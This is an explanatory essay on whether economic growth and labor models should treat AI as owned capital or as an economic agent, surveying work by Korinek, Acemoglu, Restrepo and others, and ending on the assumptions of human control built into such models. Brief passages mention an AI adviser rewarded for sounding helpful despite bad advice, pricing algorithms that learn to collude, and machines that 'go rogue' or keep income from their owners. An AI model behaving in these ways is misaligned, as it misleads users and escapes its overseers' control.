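# Modeling AI as capital or as an agent in economics

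## What do economists mean by capital, labor and an agent?

Most economic models of artificial intelligence (AI) treat it as capital, meaning something people build, own and use to make other things, like a lathe or a software license. A smaller group of economists models AI as an agent, a participant in the economy that makes its own choices. Starting from the same facts about the technology, the two approaches can lead to different conclusions about who ends up with the output, because the income from capital always goes to its owner, while an agent may spend what it earns on itself. Both approaches use some terms that have narrower meanings in economics than in ordinary speech.

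### Output and who gets paid for it

A production function is a formula that gives the output of a firm, or of a whole country, from the quantities of its inputs. Economists call these inputs factors of production and traditionally list land, labor and capital. Labor is the work people do. Capital is whatever people have produced in order to produce something else, such as machines, buildings and software. People can own capital, accumulate it and sell it, and it earns a return for its owner. Workers in a modern economy sell their time, but no one else owns them.

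The usual textbook example takes its name from Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who developed it and tested it against statistics between 1927 and 1947:

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

Y is output, K is the quantity of capital, L is the quantity of labor, and A measures the economy's overall productivity. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much capital matters relative to labor. Suppose that A is 10, α is one half, and a small economy has 4 machines and 9 workers. Output is then 10 × √(4 × 9), or 60 units.

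The same formula gives wages, if firms compete. A firm hires until a little more labor adds only as much output as it costs. With a Cobb–Douglas function, the wage is then (1 − α)Y/L, here 30/9 or about 3.33 units per worker. By the same reasoning, each machine earns its owner αY/K, or 7.5 units. The nine workers together get 30 units and the owners of the machines get 30, which accounts for all the output.

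If the number of machines rises from 4 to 16, output doubles to 120. The wage also doubles, to about 6.67, because each worker has more equipment, while the return on each machine falls by half, to 3.75. Workers as a group still receive half of the total. Economists call these fractions factor shares, and in a Cobb–Douglas economy they stay the same however many machines people build. This is because when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines, firms use 1 percent more machines per worker, and the two changes cancel. Economists call this an elasticity of substitution of one. If machines can replace workers more easily than that, adding machines reduces labor's share of income. Much of the economic debate about AI concerns how easily machines can replace workers.

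Statisticians measure the labor share directly. FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector* (2026), a page in a public database of US economic statistics, defines it as the compensation paid to labor in a sector divided by that sector's output in current dollars. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports preliminary official figures that put the share for US nonfarm business at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. (The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) gave a lower figure for the second quarter, which the bureau has presumably since revised upward.) The record low is some reason not to keep α fixed, but it is not by itself evidence about AI, because many other things can move the share.

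### The household that owns everything

In most growth models, a household owns the machines. Often a single "representative" household stands in for the whole population. It works, collects wages and the return on its capital, and decides each year how much of its income to consume and how much to save, which here means building more machines.

Go back to the economy with 4 machines and 9 workers, and suppose that a machine costs 10 units of output and that one machine in four wears out every year. The household earns 60. If it consumes 50 and spends 10 on a replacement, next year looks just like this one. If it consumes only 40, it can build two machines, start next year with 5, and produce about 67. So it gives up 10 units now for about 7 extra next year, plus smaller gains afterwards as the additional machine wears out. Whether that is a good trade depends on how patient the household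 is. Economists write its objective as

$$U = \sum_{t} \beta^{t}\, u(c_t)$$

where c is consumption in year t, u translates consumption into well-being (utility, in the jargon), and β, a number just below 1, discounts the future. A patient household has a β close to 1 and saves more.

Economists using such a model usually also treat the sum U as the measure of welfare, so when they call a policy good or bad, they normally mean that it raises or lowers U. U depends only on what households consume. Repairs and spare parts are costs, and new machines are valuable only because they allow more consumption later. Output can therefore grow without any gain in welfare, as it would in an economy that put every additional unit of output into building more machines forever.

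A model with a single household also cannot show how income is distributed among households. If some families own all the machines and others have only their labor, the factor shares describe how income is divided between the two groups.

### People in one column, machines in the other

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, made this division of roles explicit in a talk at the National Bureau of Economic Research. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, set out what he labeled classical, or "anthropocentric", economics in two columns:

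| Humans are agents | Machines are objects |
|---|---|
| They absorb consumption spending | They absorb investment spending |
| They supply labor services | They supply capital services |
| Preferences describe their behavior | Technology describes their behavior |
| Their number follows a law of motion | Their number follows a law of motion |

Economists count a worker's sandwich as consumption and a machine's new drive belt as investment, although both keep production going. The third row, preferences, matters most. Preferences are a ranking of outcomes, and a model derives what people do from that ranking and what they can afford. A machine in the model has no such ranking. The production function determines what K units of capital yield, and the model has no symbol for any goal the machine might have.

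The columns are nearly the same in the last row. A law of motion is a rule for how a quantity changes from one period to the next. The population grows at some rate, and the stock of machines grows by new investment minus wear. Korinek used this similarity to argue for treating humans and machines symmetrically, as "entities" that use up resources and supply services. His own model extends this treatment to cases where the two compete.

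National statisticians classify AI the way the right-hand column does. *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, a guidance note by the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts for the international standard on measuring GDP, places AI within an existing class of assets, computer software and databases. It recommends a separate "of which" line so that countries can tell AI from other software. Strassner's slides for the International Monetary Fund, *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, list the same subcategory. The working group observed that the existing definition of intellectual property suits products of intellect better than things that are themselves "intellectual", and proposed widening the wording to cover systems that perform tasks autonomously. Even under the wider wording, AI remains something its developers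 can sell or use for their own benefit.

The accounting rules also determine whose capital an AI system is. A firm acquires an asset if it takes on a multi-year license with the risks and rewards of ownership, but it buys a service if it pays regularly for access without a long-term contract. So a company whose staff use a chatbot every day may have no AI capital on its books, because the asset belongs to the developer.

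### When the law decides the category

Whether a worker counts as labor or capital has not always depended on the nature of the worker. On the eve of the Civil War, about 4 million people in the United States, 13 percent of the population, were legally property. They worked in every ordinary sense of the word, but buyers priced them as assets. According to Econlib, an online economics library, competition pushed the price of an enslaved person to the present value of expected output minus the cost of subsistence, maintenance and management. The average return was between 8 and 10 percent, comparable to the return on other capital at the time.

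Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, argue that economic historians who called slavery efficient had counted only the enslaver's costs. If r is what an enslaver paid to use a person's labor and c is the full cost to that person, production decisions responded only to r. Hornbeck and Logan estimate that c was far larger than r, and larger even than the value of what the person produced. Freeing one person then yields an economic gain of c − r. They estimate that the total gain from emancipation was equivalent to a 4 to 35 percent rise in US productivity, a wide range because c is hard to measure. They note in a footnote that for other kinds of capital it is generally enough to count the costs the owner already takes into account, such as depreciation.

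The parallel with AI is narrow. Slavery undoubtedly harmed the people enslaved, but whether any AI system is harmed by its use is an open question that a production function cannot answer. In both cases, though, the label "capital" can reflect legal ownership, and economists who take the category from the law also leave out what the law leaves out.

### Three things people mean by "agent"

"Agent" causes more confusion than "capital" or "labor", because software developers and economists use it differently and economists themselves use it in two ways.

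In the AI industry, an AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives two early examples from OpenAI. Operator, released in January 2025, uses a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling, and Codex, released that May, does software engineering. The term "agent" here describes how the software works, not who owns it or whose money it spends.

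In contract theory, an agent is anyone who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, as an estate agent does for a homeowner or an employee does for an employer. The principal–agent problem is the difficulty of getting the agent to do what the principal wants when the principal cannot watch everything or spell everything out in advance. AI can take the agent's place in these models. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study a principal who must give a decision either to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices fit the principal's interests better, but the person needs a reason to put effort into learning which options pay off. A principal who wants that effort may do better to leave the decision with the person, and even to spend less on making the AI reliable.

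An economic agent is a decision-maker in a model with its own objective and its own budget. The household above is the standard example. Its objective is the sum U, and its budget is the income it can spend.

The same person or thing can be an agent in one of these senses or in several. A stockbroker is her clients' agent when she trades for them and an economic agent when she spends her commission on herself. A retiree living off dividends is an economic agent but acts for nobody else. A coding tool running on a company's account is an AI agent, and it is reasonable to think of it as the company's agent too. But it isn't an economic agent, however long it runs unsupervised, because the company pays for any server it rents and keeps any money its code earns.

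Some economists would use the term "agent" more broadly. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, argue that a chatbot giving advice already has what an economic agent needs: information, a set of possible actions (its replies), and something that functions as preferences, which comes from training and which the user doesn't control. In their model, the AI's payoff depends on the conversation and on the state of the world, so it may be rewarded for sounding helpful even when its advice turns out badly. They call this "limited agency" because the user still makes or can veto every decision that matters. Their framework includes the older view of AI as a technology as a special case, in which the agent has trivial preferences.

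But this AI has an objective and no budget, and the user bears the cost of the conversation. The model can therefore be used to study bad advice, but not an AI that buys things for its own purposes.

Researchers also disagree about whether current AI systems have stable objectives. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which large language models, the text-predicting systems behind most AI agents, made choices consistent with maximizing expected utility, as a textbook economic agent would. They also cite researchers who question whether those preferences are stable, and they conclude that there is too little evidence to treat AI agents as if they were people. The experiments they discuss date from 2025 or earlier, and they warn that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

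### From calculator to autonomous actor

How much AI decides is a matter of degree, and Korinek has since proposed a scale. *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Korinek 2026), presented at the American Economic Association's meeting in January 2026, distinguishes four stages by what is left for the human to do. When AI is a calculator, the human decides and the machine computes, as in a spreadsheet. When AI is an advisor, the system recommends and a human approves; Korinek's examples are credit scoring and search ranking. A delegated agent receives objectives from a human and makes the decisions itself, as trading and ad-pricing algorithms do. An autonomous actor interprets the objectives or sets them. Korinek puts today's most advanced systems in this last stage and, with a question mark, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the work people can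 do.

The scale measures who decides and leaves out ownership. An autonomous actor could set its own goals and still own nothing, so it would not be a full economic agent. But an AI that chooses its own goals while spending someone else's money doesn't fit well in the machine category either.

Korinek thinks the world is moving quickly from advisors to delegated agents. He says economists have thought a lot about calculators and advisors but have barely begun on the other two. Hadfield and Koh have a similar impression, that economists have largely studied AI as a production tool. This may be slightly unfair to the discipline as a whole, since Hadfield and Koh themselves cite research, going back to at least 2020, on pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high without being instructed to collude. But that research covers particular markets, and the models in general use for the whole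 economy still treat AI as a tool.

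## How do standard growth and labor models represent AI?

Economists who model the whole economy usually divide production into tasks. Making a car or preparing a tax return takes many tasks, some of which machines can do and others that still need people. New technology lets machines take over more of them. Most of these models treat AI as the latest such technology, and its effect on growth and wages depends mostly on how many tasks machines take over, how badly the economy needs the remaining ones, and how fast people build more machines.

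### Automation as a rising share of tasks

Joseph Zeira published a simple version of this idea in 1998. Output depends on n tasks, each with a weight that reflects its importance:

$$Y = A X_1^{\alpha_1} X_2^{\alpha_2} \cdots X_n^{\alpha_n}, \qquad \alpha_1 + \cdots + \alpha_n = 1$$

One unit of labor performs one unit of any task. Once firms have automated a task, one unit of capital can do it instead. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that if firms assign people and machines to tasks as well as they can, the whole list reduces (apart from a constant) to

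$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

This is the Cobb–Douglas function again, but α is now the combined weight of the tasks that machines do, so automation raises α.

Suppose that the technology term A improves by 1 percent a year, the number of workers stays constant, and households always invest the same fraction of their income. Better technology raises output by 1 percent directly. Part of the extra output goes into new machines, so the capital stock grows as well, which adds another α percent to output, part of which again goes into machines. The rounds add up to 1 + α + α² and so on, which gives the growth rate of output per person:

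$$g_y = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha}$$

With α at one third, output per person grows 1.5 percent a year. If AI raised α to two thirds, it would grow 3 percent a year, even if the pace of invention did not change. Labor's share of income would fall from two thirds to one third.

Automation has been going on for at least two hundred years, but neither growth nor capital's share rose steadily over that time. The economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out in the mid-twentieth century that both were roughly stable, and the United States fit his description well for most of that century. Zeira's model therefore needs something that offsets automation's effect on growth and capital's share.

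Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed that people invent new tasks about as fast as they automate old ones. Web development, for example, did not exist as a job in 1950. If invention keeps pace with automation, the automated fraction of tasks stays constant, and so do the growth rate and the shares of income going to capital and labor.

Aghion and colleagues offer a different explanation, which borrows from William Baumol's observation that sectors with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farming became vastly more productive and now accounts for very little of national income. To capture this, they make the tasks hard to substitute for one another, so that a bakery with twice as many ovens and the same number of bakers does not sell twice as much bread. If b is the automated fraction of tasks, then

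$$Y = A\left[\, b\left(\frac{K}{b}\right)^{\rho} + (1-b)\left(\frac{L}{1-b}\right)^{\rho} \right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho < 0$$

Here K/b is the amount of capital working on each automated task and L/(1 − b) the amount of labor on each of the others. The more negative ρ is, the harder it is to make up for a shortage in one task with plenty in another. The ratio of capital's share of income to labor's share is

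$$\frac{\text{capital's share}}{\text{labor's share}} = \left(\frac{b}{1-b}\right)^{1-\rho}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\rho}$$

When ρ = −1, the elasticity of substitution is one half. If machines do half the tasks and there is one machine per worker, capital and labor each receive half of income. If the number of machines then rises to nine per worker, capital's share falls to 10 percent, because machine-made goods have become cheap and the economy is short of what only people can do. If firms also raise the share of tasks done by machines to three quarters, capital's share returns to one half.

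The shares of income going to capital and labor depend on how fast firms automate tasks relative to how fast machines accumulate. In one case that Aghion and colleagues consider, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The capital share rises from zero and levels off at around one third, even though machines end up doing almost all tasks. Labor still gets about two thirds of income for a shrinking set of indispensable tasks.

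"Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" begins with two definitions of AI, one of which is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Its models leave out the goals and represent AI as an increase in α or b. The chapter treats AI as more automation so that the model can be checked against two centuries of history. This is a real advantage, but that history includes no machines with goals of their own, so it can't show whether leaving goals out matters.

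### A small number for the next ten years

The same framework can yield a forecast if someone estimates how many tasks AI will affect soon. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result which holds that small improvements in one part of the economy raise total productivity in proportion to that part's size. The formula is

$$\text{productivity gain} = \text{share of GDP in affected tasks} \times \text{average cost saving in those tasks}$$

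If AI affects tasks that make up 5 percent of GDP and makes them 13 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.65 percent. The abstract of Acemoglu's working paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, similarly puts the gain at no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. The April 2024 draft put it at 0.71 percent, or under 0.55 percent after allowing for tasks that are hard for AI to learn. A Marginal Revolution blog post, also titled *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), stressed that these are totals for the whole decade and amount to about 0.07 percent a year. By comparison, US productivity has grown about 2 percent a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, which also reports Acemoglu's estimate that GDP will rise 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade. GDP can rise by more than productivity because firms also install more equipment, as in Zeira's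 model.

Acemoglu used productivity studies available in early 2024, so his estimate reflects what AI could do then and how people used it. A bigger dispute concerns research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's overall macroeconomic effects but leaves out the most important channels. For example, it argues that more capital-intensive research, as more fields turn to deep learning, could by itself double the rate of productivity growth. *What AI means for growth and jobs*, by Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel, also rejects the view that the effect on productivity growth will be moderate, and also distinguishes between automating the production of goods and the production of ideas. Jones and Tonetti have since built a model in which firms gradually automate both, calibrated to estimates of how much automation contributed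 to US growth over the past 70 years.

The evidence so far is closer to Acemoglu's view. Trammell and Korinek's survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), notes that the growth rate is not rising and cites a 2025 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that found only modest productivity gains from language models. But it also points out that if automated research set off an acceleration, the standard statistics would probably show little sign of it beforehand. The lack of faster growth is therefore decent evidence about AI's current effect, but much weaker evidence about its effect over the next decade.

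### What if machines can replace workers altogether?

Trammell and Korinek organize most of the theory around the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. At present, they say, that elasticity is no higher than one. Labor is then a bottleneck, and growth over the long run requires technology that makes workers more productive. They ask what would follow if AI pushed the elasticity above one, and they start with the extreme case in which a machine can do anything a worker can:

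$$Y = AK + BL$$

Here A is the output one machine produces in a year. If that output consists of machines, A is also the number of machines one machine can build in a year. No bottleneck remains, because machines can make more machines without human help.

Suppose that each of nine workers produces 1 unit a year and each machine produces 0.4. With 10 machines, output is 13 units and labor's share is 69 percent. With 1,000 machines, output is 409 units and labor's share is about 2 percent. The wage is 1 unit in both cases, so workers are no worse off, but all the additional output goes to the machines' owners. If output per machine also rises over time, the growth rate keeps rising.

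Perfect substitution is a special case, though. If people and machines differ even slightly in what they are good at, abundant machines make labor more valuable, and wages rise quickly as output grows. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages eventually return to their earlier level, once people have built equipment for the larger workforce. If the skills differ, both groups gain from specializing, although workers in the jobs the newcomers do best may lose.

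They give two reasons why wages could fall. First, people can build robots instead of tools for human workers. In their example, a robot-only sector competes for capital with a sector that uses people and equipment, and as robots improve, human workers are left with less equipment. If equipment gets a third of the income in the sector with human workers, wages rise only if technology there improves more than half as fast as the robots do. Second, land or energy that nobody can reproduce becomes the scarce input, and workers have to compete with machines for it.

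Resources slow growth less than one might expect. Trammell and Korinek put the current income share of natural resources below 5 percent. If that share stayed at 5 percent, full automation would raise capital's share from 33 to 95 percent. Using the same formula as in Zeira's model, technology that improves 1 percent a year would then produce growth of 20 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent. Their long-run results, on the assumption that inventors turn to improving machines once machines can replace workers, look like this:

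| How well machines replace workers | Scarce natural resources? | Growth | Labor's share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily but imperfectly | No | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Rise ever faster |
| Perfectly | No | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
| Easily but imperfectly | Yes | Faster, then steady | Falls to zero | Rise or fall |
| Perfectly | Yes | Faster, then steady | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |

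Labor's share of income falls to zero in every row, but wage outcomes vary widely. Nearly identical models can therefore produce forecasts that AI will make workers poorer or richer.

The effects of automating research alone are less certain. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate that implies that doubling research effort eventually raises technology by only about 26 percent. If machines did all the research but production still needed people, this would be too little for growth to sustain itself, because technology would have to at least double each time research effort doubled. Estimates for semiconductors and AI software are above that threshold, and these industries would matter most if AI were improving AI. Automating research could also cause a temporary burst of growth. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10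 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world today.

### Why wages might rise first and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the path to full automation as well as its endpoint. They divide human work into very small tasks, such as recognizing a face or adding two numbers, and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises as computers improve. The ranking may have no upper limit, in which case people will always have something to do. Or it may have one, because the human brain has a finite capacity, and then machines will eventually be able to do every task.

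If the numbers of machines and workers stay the same, wages first rise and then fall as the line moves up. The formula from Aghion and colleagues shows why. The table below is only an illustration, and it assumes that there are nine machines per worker, that ρ is again −1, and that a machine and a worker are equally good at any automated task.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labor's share |
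|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| All | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

Early automation helps workers because it frees them to concentrate on the tasks where they are scarce. Later, so few of these tasks are left that workers crowd into them and wages fall. In this example, wages stop falling at 90 percent automation, when people also start doing work that machines can do. They then compete directly with machines, so a worker earns exactly what a machine earns.

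More machines can delay the fall in wages. With 19 machines per worker instead of nine, the wage at 90 percent automation would be 3.6 instead of 1. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. But no number of machines helps after full automation, and they prove that wages then collapse however much the household in the model saves.

"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" simulates several paths of automation. When firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow forever at about the pace of the past century. If full automation arrives within 20 years, or within five, growth is about ten times faster and wages collapse as full automation approaches. The two dates come from Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. In another simulation, a burst of automation in office work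 leaves a long tail of harder tasks, and wages collapse but later recover. The paper also considers "nostalgic" jobs, such as priest or judge, which society might reserve for people even after machines could do them. With enough such jobs, wages could keep growing.

New kinds of work may not prevent the collapse. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job usually recombines old abilities. Writing prompts for a chatbot, for example, consists of deciding what you want, typing it, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If machines can already do each of these, they can do the new job as soon as someone invents it. This argument seems right for full automation, but we can infer little from it about a period when machines still lack some abilities.

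How far wages would fall is much less certain than the general shape of their path. Trammell and Korinek criticize this part of the analysis, although Korinek is an author of both papers. They say economists can observe how productive workers have been alongside machines, but not how a worker would compare with a machine that does the same job. Different assumptions about that comparison fit the historical data equally well but imply different final wages. So "collapse" accurately describes wages only relative to their peak.

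### Paying people the price of compute

Restrepo, Acemoglu's co-author on new tasks, has worked out what happens after AGI arrives in more detail. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power, or compute, into every kind of useful work. AGI makes it possible to automate everything, but the economy has a limited amount of compute, so it may not be worthwhile. In his model, the amount of a given type of work that gets done is

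$$X = L + \frac{Q}{c}$$

where L is human labor, Q is the compute assigned to the work, and c is how much compute it takes to match one unit of a person's effort. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, commend him for defining AGI in economic terms, which makes its effects easier to analyze rigorously.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and his examples include producing energy and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at the same level without holding anything up, such as crafts, hospitality or, he suggests, academic economics. As compute becomes abundant, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some of the supplementary work to people. If all work is bottleneck work, output ends up as

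$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\right)$$

where H is the number of people with skill s and A is how much output a unit of compute produces. Each person counts as the amount of compute it would take to replace them, and the wage is A times that amount. Suppose it takes 10 units of compute to do the work of one person, a unit of compute yields 2 units of output, and there are five workers. Each earns 20. With 50 units of compute the economy produces 200, and the workers get half of it. With 4,950 units it produces 10,000, and the workers still earn 20 each, now 1 percent of the total.

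People who do supplementary work earn less than the compute needed to replace them would cost, since otherwise automating their work would be profitable. Fortune (2026) presented Restrepo's paper as an argument that AGI won't automate most human work because the work isn't important enough. Restrepo more cautiously claims that much of today's work "may never be automated", and he adds that such work would not bring rising wages.

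He also shows that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as they did before it. If they didn't, some of them could form a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's because the two papers use different starting points. Restrepo compares the end of the process with an economy that has no compute. In the table above, the wage also ends where it began, at 1, after workers lose the gains they made in between. The argument assumes that compute and labor are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that farmers in the AGI-free zone could end up poorer if they had to outbid data centers for land and energy.

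Automation can change wages gradually or suddenly, depending on what limits it. If compute is scarce, tasks become worth automating one after another, and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful but know-how is scarce, firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how, and wages for some skills drop suddenly.

When any of this could happen depends partly on the amount of compute. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers have a peak capacity of about 10²¹ operations per second and that the long-run limit may be around 10⁵⁴. He puts a human brain between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸, so even on the lowest estimate, eight billion brains would far exceed all the world's computers. Trammell and Korinek report that the stock of Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, it would take roughly eight years to grow from their figure of 10 million brain equivalents in early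 2026 to eight billion, or about twice as long on the highest estimate of the brain's capacity. This calculation makes the large assumption that AI software is as efficient as a brain, and it leaves out the robots needed for physical work.

Restrepo writes that AGI systems in his model do not require human input, guidance or effort. He describes trading with "a country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. (Restrepo discloses that he has sat on Anthropic's economic advisory council since May 2025.) Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect Restrepo's paper to an older argument that compares AGIs to humans and humans to ants. According to this argument, powerful AGIs might still trade with people because the AGIs have other things to do with their time.

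In the ants story, the AGI decides whether trading with people is worth its time, but Restrepo's equations include no such decision. In the model, competitive markets direct each unit of compute to wherever it adds most to output and pay its owner A. The AGI has nothing to spend and no use for its time apart from producing what people will pay for. Restrepo therefore treats the concentration of income as a problem among people, and suggests a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land.

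### AI that works alone and belongs to someone

Some newer models let AI do considerably more than fill in for a worker on a task. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, study firms in which people ask each other for help. Every job comes with a problem of unknown difficulty. A person with knowledge z can solve a fraction z of problems, and a firm produces one unit for each problem somebody solves. A more knowledgeable "solver" can help with the rest, but answering each request takes a fraction h of the solver's time. One solver can therefore support

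$$n(z) = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

workers. If h is 0.2 and the workers can solve half their problems, that is ten workers. On their own, ten such workers and an expert who can solve 90 percent of problems would produce 5.9 units. If they only ask the expert when stuck, the ten jobs yield 9.

Ide and Talamàs then add a technology that turns compute into AI agents, all with the same knowledge. Autonomous agents can do jobs themselves or advise others, while non-autonomous agents can only advise. As examples, Ide and Talamàs cite the payments company Klarna's automation of customer service roles for the autonomous kind and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, for the non-autonomous kind.

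Who gains depends on how much the AI knows and whether it can work autonomously. When autonomous agents know about as much as workers did before AI, the most knowledgeable people gain the most because they can supervise cheap AI agents instead of human workers. The least knowledgeable people lose because they compete with AI for routine jobs and get help from less capable colleagues. When the agents know as much as the pre-AI solvers, who helped workers with harder problems, the most and least knowledgeable people both gain. Non-autonomous AI helps the least knowledgeable the most, but total output is lower than with autonomous AI, so a regulator who restricts autonomy would increase equality but reduce output.

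The price of AI explains part of this. Ide and Talamàs assume there is more compute than people can use, so some autonomous agents must work alone. An agent that solves half its problems produces 0.5 units on its own, and competition between firms pushes its rent to 0.5. If ten of these agents replace the ten human workers in the example above, the team still produces 9 units. It pays 5 in rent and the expert keeps 4, compared with the 0.9 she could make alone. Someone who can solve only 20 percent of problems gains more from an AI adviser that can't work alone. That person could earn at most 0.42 with an autonomous adviser that rents for 0.5, but nearly 0.5 with an equally knowledgeable adviser that rents for almost nothing because nobody has another use for it.

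In each case the rent goes to the owner of the compute, whom Ide and Talamàs describe as renting it to the highest bidder. They quote the economist Gillian Hadfield's view that it's time to think of AI as "a novel economic agent", and their AI agents pursue work on their own. But the ten AI agents in the example have no budgets and receive none of the five units of rent.

Jakub Growiec, an economist at the Warsaw School of Economics, divides inputs into hardware and software instead of capital and labor. Hardware is whatever performs physical actions, including machines and human muscle, and software is whatever supplies the instructions, including computer programs and human thought. The two are hard to substitute for each other, but within each group a machine can replace a person. A lathe operator contributes to both, her hands as hardware and her judgment as software. AI counts as software,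 which probably describes what it does better than "capital" does. But the framework sorts inputs by function and doesn't change who owns them. People own their own muscles and thoughts, and they also own the machines and programs.

### AGI as property by definition

Most authors leave the ownership of AI implicit, but Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, writes it into a definition. AGI is a new form of capital "characterized by its ownership, control, and economic function as a deployable asset", as opposed to an entity that earns a wage. Like machinery, it wears out and needs maintenance. National accountants reach much the same result when they record AI as a kind of software. In Stiefenhofer's first model, AGI is simply added to the other capital:

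$$Y = A\,(K + K_{AGI})^{\alpha} L^{\beta}$$

Stiefenhofer concludes that wages fall to zero as firms replace workers, but his equation implies a wage of βA(K + K_AGI)^α L^(β−1). Because β is less than one, this wage rises as the number of workers falls, and more AGI raises it further. The collapse he predicts would require machines that can easily replace workers, as in Trammell and Korinek's additive formula, and his Cobb–Douglas function rules that out.

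His second model treats AGI as a type of labor with its own quantity and wage, but the wage goes to AGI's owners rather than to AGI itself. Stiefenhofer measures "human economic power" as the fraction of all labor income that humans earn from their own work, which falls toward zero as AGI labor expands. This measure counts AGI's wages as income lost to humans, even though some humans collect them. It therefore tracks the position of people who live from work, and it would fall just as far if every person owned an equal share of the machines.

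Patrick Francois, an economist at the University of British Columbia, raised the question of ownership at the conference where Aghion and colleagues presented their chapter. Francois (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, imagines machines that do all production and invention. The last people to have invented a machine could claim the income from every later generation of machines, and nearly everyone else would have little to live on. He argues that society could then share the income without slowing growth, because human incentives would no longer affect innovation. He expects the owners to resist, and he thinks the countries that protect property most strongly today may manage the change worst.

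Francois also asks what goals the machines would pursue. He thinks people would have to keep revising these goals, since a goal that a society programs in 2035 may no longer be acceptable to it in 2050. In his example, people come to care about animals in a way that their earlier instructions ignored. He expects that people would mainly work on finding out what the machines are doing, explaining it to citizens and settling on new goals. This depends on the machines accepting the new goals. Francois mentions that machines could go rogue and work against human welfare, but he assumes that their designers will have built in fail-safes and explicitly sets that case aside.

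## Where do these models assume human control?

Francois had to exclude rogue machines explicitly. Most economists don't, because their starting equations already exclude the case. For example, *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026) models the whole economy with AI as "a distinct capital input". Treating AI as capital already assumes that AI obeys its owner.

These models build in human control implicitly, through at least six assumptions in the objective, the budget line, the production function and the sums over households. Any one of them can fail while the others hold. For example, an AI might choose every investment on behalf of owners who still collect all the income.

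### Six assumptions in a small economy

Suppose that machines do all the work in a small economy and that each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year:

$$Y = 0.5K$$

With 200 units of capital, output is 100. Five percent of the capital, 10 units, wears out each year. People consume 70 units and invest 30, so the capital stock grows by 20 units, or 10 percent, and output grows just as fast. (The numbers are only an illustration.) The budget line of the household that owns the machines is

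$$c_t + k_{t+1} = (1+r)\,k_t, \qquad 70 + 220 = 1.45 \times 200$$

Here k_t is the capital the household starts the year with, and k_{t+1} is the capital it carries into the next year. The return r is 45 percent because each unit of capital yields 0.5 and loses 0.05 to wear.

Economists judge this economy by the sum U from the household model, which counts only people's consumption. Even an economist who takes machine welfare seriously may count it only as part of a person's utility. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Trammell, 2026) describes a utilitarian who can turn capital into happy artificial minds. If she devotes a fraction p of her capital K to this, her utility includes a term αpK, where α is the value she puts on each mind. If she stopped valuing the minds, α would be zero and their happiness would no longer count.

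In the budget line, all income from capital goes to households. The 290 units on the right-hand side are the 200 units of capital they started with plus the year's 90 units of output after wear. If the machines kept 20 units, households would have only 270 to consume or save, but the standard line has no term for those 20.

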